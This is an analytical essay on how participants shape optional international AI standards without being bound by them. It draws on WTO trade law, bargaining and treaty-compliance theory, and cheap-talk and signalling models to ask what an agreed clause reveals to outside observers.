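# Influence without obligation in international AI standard-setting forums

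## How a participant can shape a standard without being bound by it

Engineers from American, Chinese and European companies help write international standards for artificial intelligence (AI), but taking part in the drafting, or even voting yes, does not oblige their employers or governments to apply the result. This arrangement can be called "optional adoption". The engineers meet in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two bodies that run procedures for drafting and approving standards. Kerry (2024), in *Small yards, big tents*, counted 17 standards and reports from this committee, with 27 more in progress. Forums that set standards for tinned fish and internet protocols work on much the same terms.

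A standard is a published technical document that sets requirements, test methods or guidance, and that nobody must follow unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. A technical regulation is a technical requirement that a government makes compulsory. The two can contain the same words. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that covers both, distinguishes them chiefly by whether compliance is mandatory.

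Transposition means writing an international text into domestic law or regulation. National adoption is weaker, because a country's standards body republishes an ISO text as a national standard that is only as voluntary as the original. The body can republish the text word for word or with its own deviations marked, using the methods in ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005).

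Stringency is how much a text requires of those who follow it. A standard that requires an AI developer to keep records of its safety tests is less stringent than one that also sets a pass mark. Under consensus, a text passes only if no participant sustains a formal objection, though the exact meaning of consensus differs between forums. The ISO/IEC procedures refer to resolving "substantial objections", so someone has to decide which objections are substantial.

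### Degrees of obligation

Forums differ in how much they ask of the people and countries that take part. From the lightest duty to the heaviest:

1. Attending. Anyone may join the mailing lists and meetings of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes core internet protocols, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) note in *Taking Standards Seriously*.
2. Commenting. ISO circulates its drafts and invites recipients to send objections and corrections.
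3. Voting. A national standards body can vote yes on an ISO draft and never publish the text at home.
4. Having to consider adoption. Under a 1998 treaty on vehicle rules, a country that votes for a text must put it through its own rule-making process, which may end in a refusal.
5. Having to explain non-adoption. A WTO member whose product rules significantly affect trade must justify them, including any departure from international standards, when another member asks.
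6. Having to adopt. In the European Union (EU), a "harmonised" standard, one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request, overrides the national standards of member states.
7. Having to accept others' approvals. Under a 1958 vehicle treaty, a country that applies one of its regulations must admit parts that another such country has approved. This duty is called mutual recognition.

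The important distinction is between voting on a standard and having to consider adopting it. Through the vote, a participant deals only with the text, but once it has to consider adoption, it must do something about its own rules or its own market. Even a duty to adopt can be narrower than it seems. In Europe, the duty falls on national standards bodies, and a manufacturer can usually still show by other means that its product meets the law.

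The heavier duties do not always follow from the lighter ones. A WTO member can owe an explanation for departing from a standard it voted against or did not help write.

### States, standards bodies and employees

People often say that "China" or "the United States" supported a standard without distinguishing between three kinds of participant that can promise very different things.

Only a state can sign a treaty, pass a law or issue a technical regulation, so only a state can commit itself to transposing a standard into domestic law. But an official who votes for a standard in a technical committee does not change domestic law by doing so, and the legislature may decline to change it.

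A national standards body casts its country's vote in ISO or IEC and decides what to publish as a national standard, but it cannot make that standard compulsory. Governments designate these bodies, but as Kerry explains, some are part of government and others are independent. The American National Standards Institute is a private nonprofit, and the US government takes part in its system mainly as a convenor and one stakeholder among many. China's equivalent is part of the state, under the market regulator. A yes vote from the Chinese body is therefore stronger evidence of official policy than a yes vote from the American one, though neither makes law. The WTO treaty requires governments to ensure that their own central standards bodies follow a code of good practice, but for private bodies it requires only "such reasonable measures as may be available".

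A firm's employee can also take part as an expert. In ISO, a national body or partner organisation appoints the expert to a working group, the small group that drafts the standard, where the expert acts in a personal capacity. Working groups now matter more because the directives that took effect in October 2026 require one for every ISO project (ISO, 2026). The expert can write whole clauses but cannot commit the country or the employer, so a company may supply the editor of a standard and still build its products differently. ISO asks about the company's own affairs only on patents, inviting everyone who receives a draft to disclose any patent rights the text might involve.

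### Why take part, and why forums allow it

Drafting a standard takes years of staff time, so a participant that doesn't plan to adopt it needs another reason to take part. One reason is to influence the rules that rivals will face. A firm or state can ignore a standard at home while customers and regulators elsewhere apply it to everyone who sells in their markets. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that some participants use standards projects to pursue "their specific public policy or trade interests". The federation has a stake in market-led standards and names no offender, so its complaint is better evidence that insiders recognise the behaviour than of how common it is. Kerry similarly describes a Chinese strategy that combines wider participation in international bodies with an effort to promote standards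 that serve Chinese interests.

Exporters have a defensive version of the same motive. If a foreign government is likely to copy the standard's text, an exporter wants its product to comply with it.

Participants also benefit from early information, because they see possible future regulation long before the public does. The cover of a draft of ISO/IEC's *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018) warns voters to judge drafts partly by their "potential to become standards to which reference may be made in national regulations".

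A participant may also come to stop or soften a text. Under consensus, a single sustained objection can do much to achieve this. Where a forum votes, the objector can be outvoted, as Russia and China were when the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, set residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner. Global Farmer Network, an advocacy group for farmers, regretted in *Ractopamine Maximum Residue Standards Approved by Codex* that the two countries might keep their import restrictions anyway, and accepted that WTO rules could not force a country to import.

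Prestige is harder to document because hardly anyone gives it as a reason for taking part. A government that wants to look like a technological power benefits from chairing the committee whether or not it uses the committee's output.

Trade law also pushes countries to take part. Under Article 2.6 of the WTO treaty, members "shall play a full part", within the limits of their resources, in preparing international standards for products that they regulate or expect to regulate. The article does not specify how members should vote, so it does not oblige them to support the resulting standard.

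Forums admit participants who are free not to adopt the resulting standard partly for their knowledge. Mueller and Yoo rest much of their case for private AI standards on the claim that open committees draw on the people closest to the technology. They concede that those with the deepest expertise often have interests at odds with the public's.

A forum also has a legal reason to admit participants that have not committed to adopting its standards. The WTO treaty defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. If a forum admitted only committed adopters, its texts might no longer count as international standards in trade law. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels in the United States, describes how the WTO's judges check whether a body has followed principles such as transparency, openness and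 consensus before they give its standards legal weight. In that dispute, they refused to treat an international agreement's definition of "dolphin-safe" as an international standard because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

The last reason is that a country unwilling to commit today may adopt the text in five years, and is more likely to if the drafters dealt with its objections. The ISO/IEC procedures make the same link, calling consensus a necessary condition for standards "that will be accepted and widely used". Whether gaining that acceptance weakens the text is disputed.

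### The trade rule that gives optional texts their weight

This matters to governments largely because an optional standard may not stay optional everywhere. The main reason is Article 2.4 of the WTO treaty. When a government needs a technical regulation and relevant international standards exist or are about to be completed, the government "shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis" for its regulation. This duty comes with WTO membership, whether or not the country voted for the standards.

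The treaty allows an exception when a standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include national security, human health and safety, and the environment. According to the preamble, no country should be prevented from protecting these things at the level it considers appropriate. So a government that wants more safety than a weak standard offers can reasonably argue that the standard is ineffective for its purpose. Under Article 12.4, developing countries also should not be expected to base their rules on standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

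Still, following the standard is easier for a government than departing from it. If a regulation pursues an objective listed in the treaty and accords with the international standard, Article 2.5 establishes a presumption that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, which a complaining country must rebut. A government that departs from the standard does not get this presumption. If its rule may significantly affect trade, it must also publish early notice, notify other members, take their comments into account and, if they ask, identify where possible the parts that deviate. In an emergency, it can regulate first and notify immediately afterwards.

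A dispute over sardines shows how much force a voluntary standard can have. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, had a regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A voluntary Codex standard from 1978 covered 20 species besides the European one and let sellers call them sardines with a qualifier, such as the name of a country. Peru used this standard to challenge the EC regulation, and in September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled for Peru.

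The judges rejected the EC's defences, including its argument that its regulation was older than the treaty. They held that Article 2.4 covers rules already in force when the treaty took effect. They also agreed with the first-instance panel that a country cannot sensibly help to develop a standard and then claim that an earlier domestic rule excuses it from using that standard. Otherwise, any government could avoid having to use a standard by regulating first.

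The EC argued next that only standards adopted by consensus count. The judges disagreed, observing that the treaty's drafters had left out the consensus requirement in ISO and IEC's own definition of a standard. A forum may still require consensus for its own purposes, but under the ruling a country can lose a vote on an optional text and later face that text in a trade dispute.

The last dispute was over the meaning of "as a basis". The EC argued that a "rational relationship" between standard and regulation was enough, and its regulation did copy the Codex clause that reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European species. The Appellate Body required a very strong and very close relationship. It did not define this further, because a regulation that contradicts the standard plainly fails, and a regulator may not choose which relevant parts of the standard to follow. The EC won one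 point, on the burden of proof. The panel had required the EC to prove that the standard was unsuitable, whereas the Appellate Body required Peru to prove that it was suitable, but found that Peru had done so.

Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, concludes that Codex standards take away national regulators' discretion even though they are not binding. That is fair for a case like the sardines dispute, where the regulation directly conflicted with the standard, but too strong as a general rule. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement does not oblige any country to regulate, and it is enforced only when another government considers a complaint worth bringing. The agreement also covers products but not services, which is a significant gap for AI that customers use over the internet.

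Trade law is only one way an optional standard can become required in practice, a process that can be called hardening. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute, or treat compliance with it as sufficient proof of compliance with the law. Public and private buyers can require it in contracts, as the ICC paper urges governments to do in their procurement. Courts may use it as a measure of reasonable care. Sometimes market pressure is enough, because customers stop buying from firms without the certificate.

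A standard can harden without anyone agreeing to it. In 2005, Codex abolished the procedure by which governments notified their acceptance of its standards, but the standards' legal consequences remained. Steve Suppan, of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, wrote about the difficulty the abolition left for officials and consumer groups who wanted the standards to be more than possible evidence in WTO disputes.

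This raises two questions for AI. What happens to safety standards when states and firms can shape them without promising to follow them, knowing that the standards may later become compulsory? And when a forum produces a text that every participant could accept, can outsiders learn anything from it about what those participants intend to do?

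## What bargaining theory predicts about the strictness of optional standards

Requiring everyone in a forum to agree is likely to produce weak standards if objectors care what the text says. The least willing participant can hold up the text until the others weaken it enough to be acceptable, which leaves a lowest-common-denominator standard. But a participant that will never have to follow the standard has much less reason to care what it says. Research on treaties and standards committees helps show when the need for agreement weakens standards.

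### High compliance and shallow agreements

By the mid-1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the compliance record but disputed what it proved. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The paper gives the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

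She failed to measure the difficulty of the music. The equivalent for treaties is depth, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In the paper's model, two states set tariffs in repeated rounds. In any single round, each gains by raising its own tariff, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual low tariffs to mutual high ones. If one cheats, the other can punish it by raising tariffs for some number of rounds. The treaty holds only if the cheat loses at least as much from the punishment as it gained. As the agreed tariff cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the treaty. In the numerical example, tariffs would be 100 percent without a treaty, and states value the next round 5 percent less than the current one. A 5 percent cut needs two rounds of punishment to hold, and even permanent punishment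 supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

Their historical cases mostly fit the prediction. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the WTO, they also removed the losing country's veto over dispute rulings. The case closest to a standards committee is the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution. Countries reached consensus on it by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* adds the later example of Russia's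 target under the Kyoto climate protocol. The target used 1990 as its baseline, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge emissions cuts before it promised any.

There is some evidence against this argument. The START treaty cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that this cut is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer exists. Their reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the argument depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

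This model predicts that if everyone follows a text without enforcement, the text probably required little change. It does not predict that an optional forum will produce a weak text, because voting yes there does not commit a participant to comply. The prediction about compliance applies only where each participant gains by deviating. A company can save money by skipping a costly safety test while its rivals run it, but a manufacturer that ignores a standard for plug shapes makes plugs that do not fit.

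### Why governments choose softer forms

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes agreements by how binding the obligations are, how precise the rules are, and how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply them. Hard law scores high on all three. An ISO standard with a numerical limit and a test method can be very precise while placing no obligation on anyone.

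Abbott and Snidal's theory, which has no equations, assumes that states, firms and activists design agreements deliberately to solve particular problems, and it compares the advantages and drawbacks of each design. Hard law makes commitments more credible than softer forms do, but it is harder to negotiate and takes more control away from governments. Softer forms also help parties with different interests compromise, and they help when nobody is sure how a rule will work out. Abbott and Snidal conclude that actors often choose soft law because it suits the problem better, so a non-binding text is not necessarily a failed attempt at a binding one.

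This suggests that negotiators can agree on stricter terms by making them less binding. A government that would refuse a strict limit in a treaty may accept the same limit as guidance. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer another reason to choose soft law, which they call loss avoidance. Harder law deters more violations, but the violator loses more from each one that still occurs, and the other parties do not recover all of that loss. States that expect some violations may therefore prefer a softer rule.

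Legally binding agreements can also require little of their parties. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) separates an agreement's legal status from how much it requires. One of his examples is the legally binding 2002 treaty on nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia. The White House described the treaty as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced.

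### Consensus as a contest of waiting

Treaty theory explains little about what happens inside a drafting committee. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, a working paper; final version Farrell and Simcoe 2012) models the committee as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up waiting.

In the model, two sponsors each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. They cannot pay each other or merge their proposals, and neither earns anything until one concedes. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor earns W times q and the other sponsor earns L times q, where W is larger than L. The measure of vested interest is v = (W − L)/L, so when v = 1 the winner earns twice as much as the loser.

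Conceding has the same expected value for a sponsor whatever the quality of its own proposal, but winning is worth more to a sponsor with a better one. Sponsors of better proposals therefore hold out longer, and in the symmetric equilibrium the better proposal wins. The price is delay. A sponsor with quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v/r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)],

where r is the discount rate, μ is average quality, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as q. Doubling the vested interest doubles the wait.

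Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and v = 1. A sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for nearly six years, by which time the standard has lost a quarter of its value to delay. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral member who can break the deadlock may do better by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. With these numbers, the best time to step in is after about two years and four months. Delays of this size are realistic. The IEC's 1991 annual report, which they cite, gave a mean development time of 87 months.

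This model has no lowest-common-denominator text, because the sponsors cannot compromise. Real committees often compromise, for example by adding options that let each vendor keep its own design. The model also assumes that both sponsors prefer either standard to none. That assumption fits a choice between two connectors better than a safety rule, since a company that would rather have no rule loses nothing by waiting.

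For optional standards, the useful variable is v, the value of winning. Winning is worth more if a law will later require the chosen design, so the prospect of such a law should slow the committee down. Simcoe found that decisions on internet standards were slower where vested interests were larger.

### A worked illustration

A small example, invented for illustration, connects these ideas to stringency. Five participants will tolerate stringency of up to 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. A participant with ceiling c accepts a text of stringency s if

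p(s − c) ≤ k.

Here p is the chance that the text becomes mandatory for that participant, and k is the staff time and goodwill it would lose by blocking the text. The left side is the burden the participant expects from strictness above its ceiling. Rearranging gives the strictest text it will accept, s = c + k/p.

If p and k are the same for everyone, the participant with the ceiling of 2 sets the limit. In the table, k = 1, and participants who have a choice are assumed to adopt only texts within their own ceilings.

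| Chance that the text becomes required | Strictest text that all five accept | Participants that would adopt it by choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 0 |

When the text is certain to become mandatory, it is nearly as weak as the common view predicts. When the chance is one in five, the committee can approve a text of 7, although three of its members would not follow it voluntarily. At one in eight, it can approve even the strictest text on the scale. Truly optional texts can therefore be strict, and they should also have fewer willing adopters. A weak text may indicate that the participants expect to have to follow it.

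A weak text may reflect either a high chance of hardening (p) or a low cost of blocking (k). An outsider cannot tell which without other evidence, because the outcome depends only on the ratio of k to p. A text of 3, for example, fits p = 1 and k = 1 just as well as p = 0.2 and k = 0.2. The formula also doesn't predict that drafters will write the strictest text they can pass, since someone has to push for it. A strict text may be little more than cheap talk, since there is almost no risk in approving demands one never expects to face.

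Strictness also differs from depth, which is how much a standard changes what its adopters do. If only the participants with ceilings of 7 and 9 adopt the standard set at 7, and both already worked to that level, the strict standard does not change their behavior.

If the chances differ between participants, the least willing one may not set the limit. Suppose the government of the participant with the ceiling of 4 always writes such standards into law, so its p is 1, while p is 0.1 for the rest. That participant will accept nothing above 5, whereas the participant with the ceiling of 2 would accept anything on the scale. The strongest objections then come from the participant most likely to be bound by the standard.

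### When the assumptions change

The formula counts only the burden a standard might place on the participant itself, but many participants also care about what it does to others. Suppose hardening would bind everyone at once, and each point of stringency is worth half a point to the participant because its rivals have to bear it. Its condition becomes p(s − c) − 0.5ps ≤ k, which doubles the strictest text it will accept. With certain hardening and k = 1, the participant with the ceiling of 2 now accepts 6 instead of 3. If the gain from binding rivals is as large as its own burden, it accepts any text. A company whose product already passes may push for a strict standard because it expects a law to follow. In that case, a strict text no longer suggests that the participants expect it to stay optional.

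A participant may instead want to dilute its rivals' rules. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, criticise earlier work for treating hard and soft instruments almost exclusively as alternatives or complements, and show that they often work against each other. WTO law makes this tactic attractive for standards, since a weak international text can support a complaint against a stricter national regulation. Such a participant cares about the chance that the text affects rules abroad, so it may resist strict clauses even when p is zero at home. In that case, the prediction that optional texts will be strict fails. Unlike a participant engaged in ordinary blocking, this one wants a weak standard to exist and will vote for it.

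Drafters who want to raise rivals' costs can write strict requirements where competitors' products fall short and loose ones where their own do. This affects how strictness varies within a standard more than its overall level. A single ten-point scale can't show this variation, so the prediction to test is that strictness will differ from one requirement to another.

The result weakens most when participants can block a text without consequence to themselves. If k is zero, no participant accepts anything above its ceiling unless p is also zero, so the text stays at 2 whether hardening is certain or has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Forums can reduce the problem by voting. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes decisions without consensus, along with soft law, as ways to moderate the costs of collective decision-making, which include the risk of paralysis. The ISO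 rules that Farrell and Simcoe quote allow a two-thirds majority to approve a draft standard, provided that the committee makes every attempt to resolve negative votes. With five participants, approval takes four votes, and the text rises from 2 to 4 even when k is zero.

Drafters may also care about being right. An engineer with a professional reputation may refuse to write a number into a standard if the test data do not support it, even if the number would barely affect the employer. If all the drafters believe 5 is the correct level and refuse to exceed it, the text rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as hardening becomes less likely, but no further. Optional status still removes an obstacle to strictness, but it no longer leads to requirements stricter than the drafters think correct.

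Finally, participants approve a text based on how likely they think it is to become required later, and they may be badly wrong. Biffi (2025), in *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, finds it puzzling that states regularly enter agreements whose implications they know little about, and product standards are a central example. Few people who approved the Codex sardine standard can have expected it to count against a European regulation 24 years later. If participants underestimate this risk, they may accept a strict text because it looks optional, and the text may still become required.

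### Predictions that case evidence can test

1. Comparable participants should write stricter texts when adoption is optional than when it is compulsory, and fewer of them should adopt the optional ones. The two vehicle treaties allow a fairly direct comparison. If optional texts prove just as weak, free blocking or dilution becomes the more likely explanation.
2. Objections should increase after a government announces that it will use a standard in law. Dated drafts and comments can show this. If the drafters had already removed the strict clauses before anyone expected hardening, the main argument fails for that case.
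3. The strongest objections should come from the participants most exposed to hardening, and should concentrate on clauses that their own products or existing rules do not meet.
4. Committees should take longer when more money depends on the outcome, especially where the proposals leave no room for compromise.
5. Where each participant gains by deviating and nobody enforces the text, wide adoption should go with little change in practice. Testing this requires data on what firms or states did before the standard existed, because adoption counts alone cannot reveal depth.
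6. If participants are using a standard against rivals, its strict clauses should match what its sponsors already do, and those sponsors should favour making it compulsory.

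## What an agreed minimum tells an outside observer

A regulator or journalist who reads an international standard usually knows little about the negotiations behind it. Even if every participant accepted a clause, their acceptance is weak evidence that they do what it requires if accepting it placed little burden on them, and under optional adoption it may have placed none.

### Four possible inferences

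Take an invented clause in a standard for AI developers: "have outsiders test each new model before release". An observer might treat it as evidence of any of these:

1. The practice is technically sound, meaning that outside testers find faults the developer misses.
2. The developers on the committee already use outside testers.
3. They intend to keep using them, even when a test would delay a launch.
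4. They disagree about something nearby. The clause leaves open who picks the testers, perhaps because the committee couldn't settle it.

A company's view of outside testing can differ from its practice. A company may believe that outside testing works and still decline to pay for it. Another may use outside testers today because one customer insists, and stop when the contract ends.

Committees are better placed to judge whether a practice is sound than to judge companies' intentions. Their members know the subject, and rivals have reason to point out a method that doesn't work. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 20 percent chance of spotting a flaw and objecting, the flaw gets through only about 11 percent of the time. Reviewers who trained together and read the same papers are unlikely to be fully independent, but a clause that survives review is still some evidence that the practice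 works. Review provides no comparable evidence about intentions, because each company knows only its own.

### Cheap talk

A signal is an observable act or text that should change an observer's estimate of something hidden. Voting for an optional clause is close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can reveal when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

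*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, presents a simple version. Adapted to this subject, the model has a developer who knows how careful its safety practice is, measured by a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator chooses a level of trust, a, and wants it to equal θ, while the developer wants it to be higher than θ by b. The regulator's loss is (θ − a)² and the developer's is (θ + b − a)².

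If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer at 0.5 would report 0.5 + b, so only ranges are believable. A developer at the boundary between two ranges must be equally content with the trust it gets from either one, which makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If b is 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, split at 0.3, and the regulator responds with trust of 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. If b is 0.01, there can be seven ranges. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly convey anything. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

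The highest range is always the widest, so the most favorable message is the least precise. An agreed minimum is similarly imprecise, even when participants are sincere, because it groups companies that barely meet it with companies that far exceed it. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make any informative.

Cheap talk is more credible when it compares options than when it praises them all. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The seller can't credibly call both excellent, but can credibly name the better one, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a committee's choice between two test methods may deserve more belief than its general enthusiasm for testing. This reasoning requires that the seller not care which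 good the buyer takes, a condition that a company with a patent on one of the test methods doesn't meet.

Separate reports from two developers can also help a regulator, because it can compare them. If the regulator can respond to a contradiction in a way that hurts both developers, each may do best by telling the truth. A consensus text removes this check because the participants settle their differences before the outsider sees anything.

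### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea that a costly signal works if it is more expensive for those who lack the quality being signaled. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a regulator's trust, and outside testing costs 6 for a developer with sound models but 14 for one that would have to repair its models first. Only the developer with sound models will pay for testing, so the regulator can infer from the payment that its models are sound. Sending an engineer to a committee costs perhaps 2 for either developer, so both will send one and the regulator can't tell them apart. Years of drafting work are expensive, but they show only that a company cares about the text, which may be because it wants to weaken it.

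*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) says state leaders can make a signal costly either by sinking costs, such as by mobilising troops, or by tying their hands, which means arranging to suffer at home if they back down. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats the same two mechanisms as major ways international institutions might influence states. A developer sinks costs when it builds a test laboratory, and ties its hands when it promises customers a refund if it skips a test. Voting yes on an optional standard does neither, unless the developer also announces that it will comply and has a reputation to lose.

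*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie. Test logs that an auditor can inspect are near the verifiable end. A declaration of conformity that exposes the signatory to prosecution is somewhere in the middle.

### Shopping for a lenient forum

Participants choose a forum with their audience in mind. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study a sponsor who needs an endorsement to persuade users. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement persuades more people.

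Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model compactly. A user's benefit is a + b + c, where a is the proposal's visible appeal, b is its hidden quality, and c is what the sponsor concedes to users, such as free use of a patent. The certifier learns b and endorses the proposal if

a + b + c + απ ≥ 0.

Here π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives it, so a more lenient certifier has a higher α. Users know this and adopt an endorsed proposal only if their expected benefit is at least zero.

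This example leaves out concessions and sets π at 1, with b equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Users will not adopt a proposal with a = −0.3 on its own appeal. A certifier that gives the sponsor's profit no weight (α = 0) endorses it 35 percent of the time. The sponsor does better with α = 0.7, which raises the chance of endorsement to 70 percent and leaves users only just willing to adopt. With any higher α, users would disregard the endorsement. If a is −0.6, the most lenient certifier that users will still believe has α = 0.4, and the chance of endorsement falls to 40 percent. Sponsors pick the most lenient certifier that still convinces users, so those with weaker proposals need tougher certifiers.

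Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies. As predicted, those friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger in fields where many bodies competed. The evidence is correlational and concerns patent rules, where the users are engineers and firms that can refuse a bad standard. Safety standards often lack that check, because the people at risk from an unsafe product may not be the ones who buy it, and a legislator may not know which forums are lenient. In that case, the sponsor can go to a more lenient forum and still have its standard accepted.

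Two papers bear on how to interpret an approval. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi model pass/fail tests and find that the party being tested chooses either the softest or the toughest one available, depending on how precise the tests are. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole consider sellers who first apply to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then try a less demanding one if it rejects them. An outsider who sees only the final approval can't tell how many rejections came before it.

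### Do treaties change members or select them?

States that join a treaty often behave as it requires, but they might have done so anyway, as Downs and colleagues argued. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty allows a fairly direct test of this. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. A country can stay in the IMF without accepting Article VIII, so researchers can compare members that accepted it with those that didn't.

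von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Restrictions were in place in 26 percent of the yearly observations for countries that had accepted, and in 76 percent of those for countries that had not. But the change came early. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF generally urged countries to accept only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

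An earlier study by Beth Simmons estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein corrected for unobserved reasons to accept, such as a government's commitment to liberal policy, and concluded that selection explained between 31 and 95 percent of the estimated effect. The remaining effect was a 13-point reduction in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost none from the second year on. On this account, acceptance is informative mainly because it is hard to qualify for.

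Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that doesn't intend to comply will usually stay out, and one that has joined may resist a later temptation to break the treaty because it has staked its reputation. A country may also change its policy early because it plans to join, in which case the treaty partly caused the change.

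Simmons and Hopkins raise serious statistical objections to von Stein's model. One of its variables predicts acceptance almost perfectly, so its estimates would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for selection and kept the rest of the model fixed, the estimated first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, mainly how to account for time.

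They then matched countries that accepted Article VIII with similar ones that didn't, using trade membership and openness to capital as rough measures of political will. Countries that accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions in the following year (95 percent confidence interval, 3.9 to 43.1). The size of the treaty's own effect remains uncertain because the interval is wide and the method assumes that no unmeasured difference between the matched countries matters, which is the point in dispute.

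Both sides agree that accepting Article VIII selects for governments willing to comply, and this point is more useful to an outside observer. The selection depends on a demanding entry process and a public promise, and a vote for an optional standard involves neither. An observer who wants a comparable signal can look for a later step with a real entry requirement, such as an audited certificate or a law that transposes the text.

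### How far one clause should move an estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that all major developers would follow a certain practice anyway. Before seeing the standard, an observer gives H a probability of 0.3. If H is true, the clause requiring the practice appears in the text with probability 0.9. If H is false, at least one developer would rather not follow the practice. When adoption is binding, that developer fights the clause, and the probability that it appears falls to 0.2. When adoption is optional, the developer has much less reason to fight, as in the earlier example about stringency, and the probability is 0.7.

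Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once the observer has seen the clause. In the binding case it is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

In the optional case, 0.7 replaces 0.2 in the last term, and the result is 0.27 / 0.76, or about 0.36. The observer's confidence barely changes, although it more than doubles in the other case, where the same companies accept the same words.

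If the clause is missing, the probability of H falls to about 0.05 in the binding case and 0.13 in the optional one. For an optional text, a missing clause therefore changes the estimate much more than a present one, but it is also rarer, since the clause appears 76 percent of the time. A single holdout makes H false even if nine out of ten developers already comply, so a low probability for H doesn't mean that most developers reject the practice.

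With these numbers, six independent optional texts with the same clause provide only as much evidence as a single binding text, and forums that share members and copy one another's drafts aren't independent. The prospect that an optional text will harden into a binding one matters more, because it gives unwilling developers a reason to resist. If that prospect reduces the 0.7 to 0.45, the clause's presence raises the probability of H to 0.46.

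### Clauses that disappear for ordinary reasons

Committees also drop clauses because a deadline arrives or nobody has good data. Suppose this removes half the clauses that would otherwise have appeared, whether or not H is true.

| Adoption | Clauses dropped for unrelated reasons | H if the clause is present | H if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | None | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Optional | None | 0.36 | 0.13 |
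| Binding | Half | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Optional | Half | 0.36 | 0.27 |

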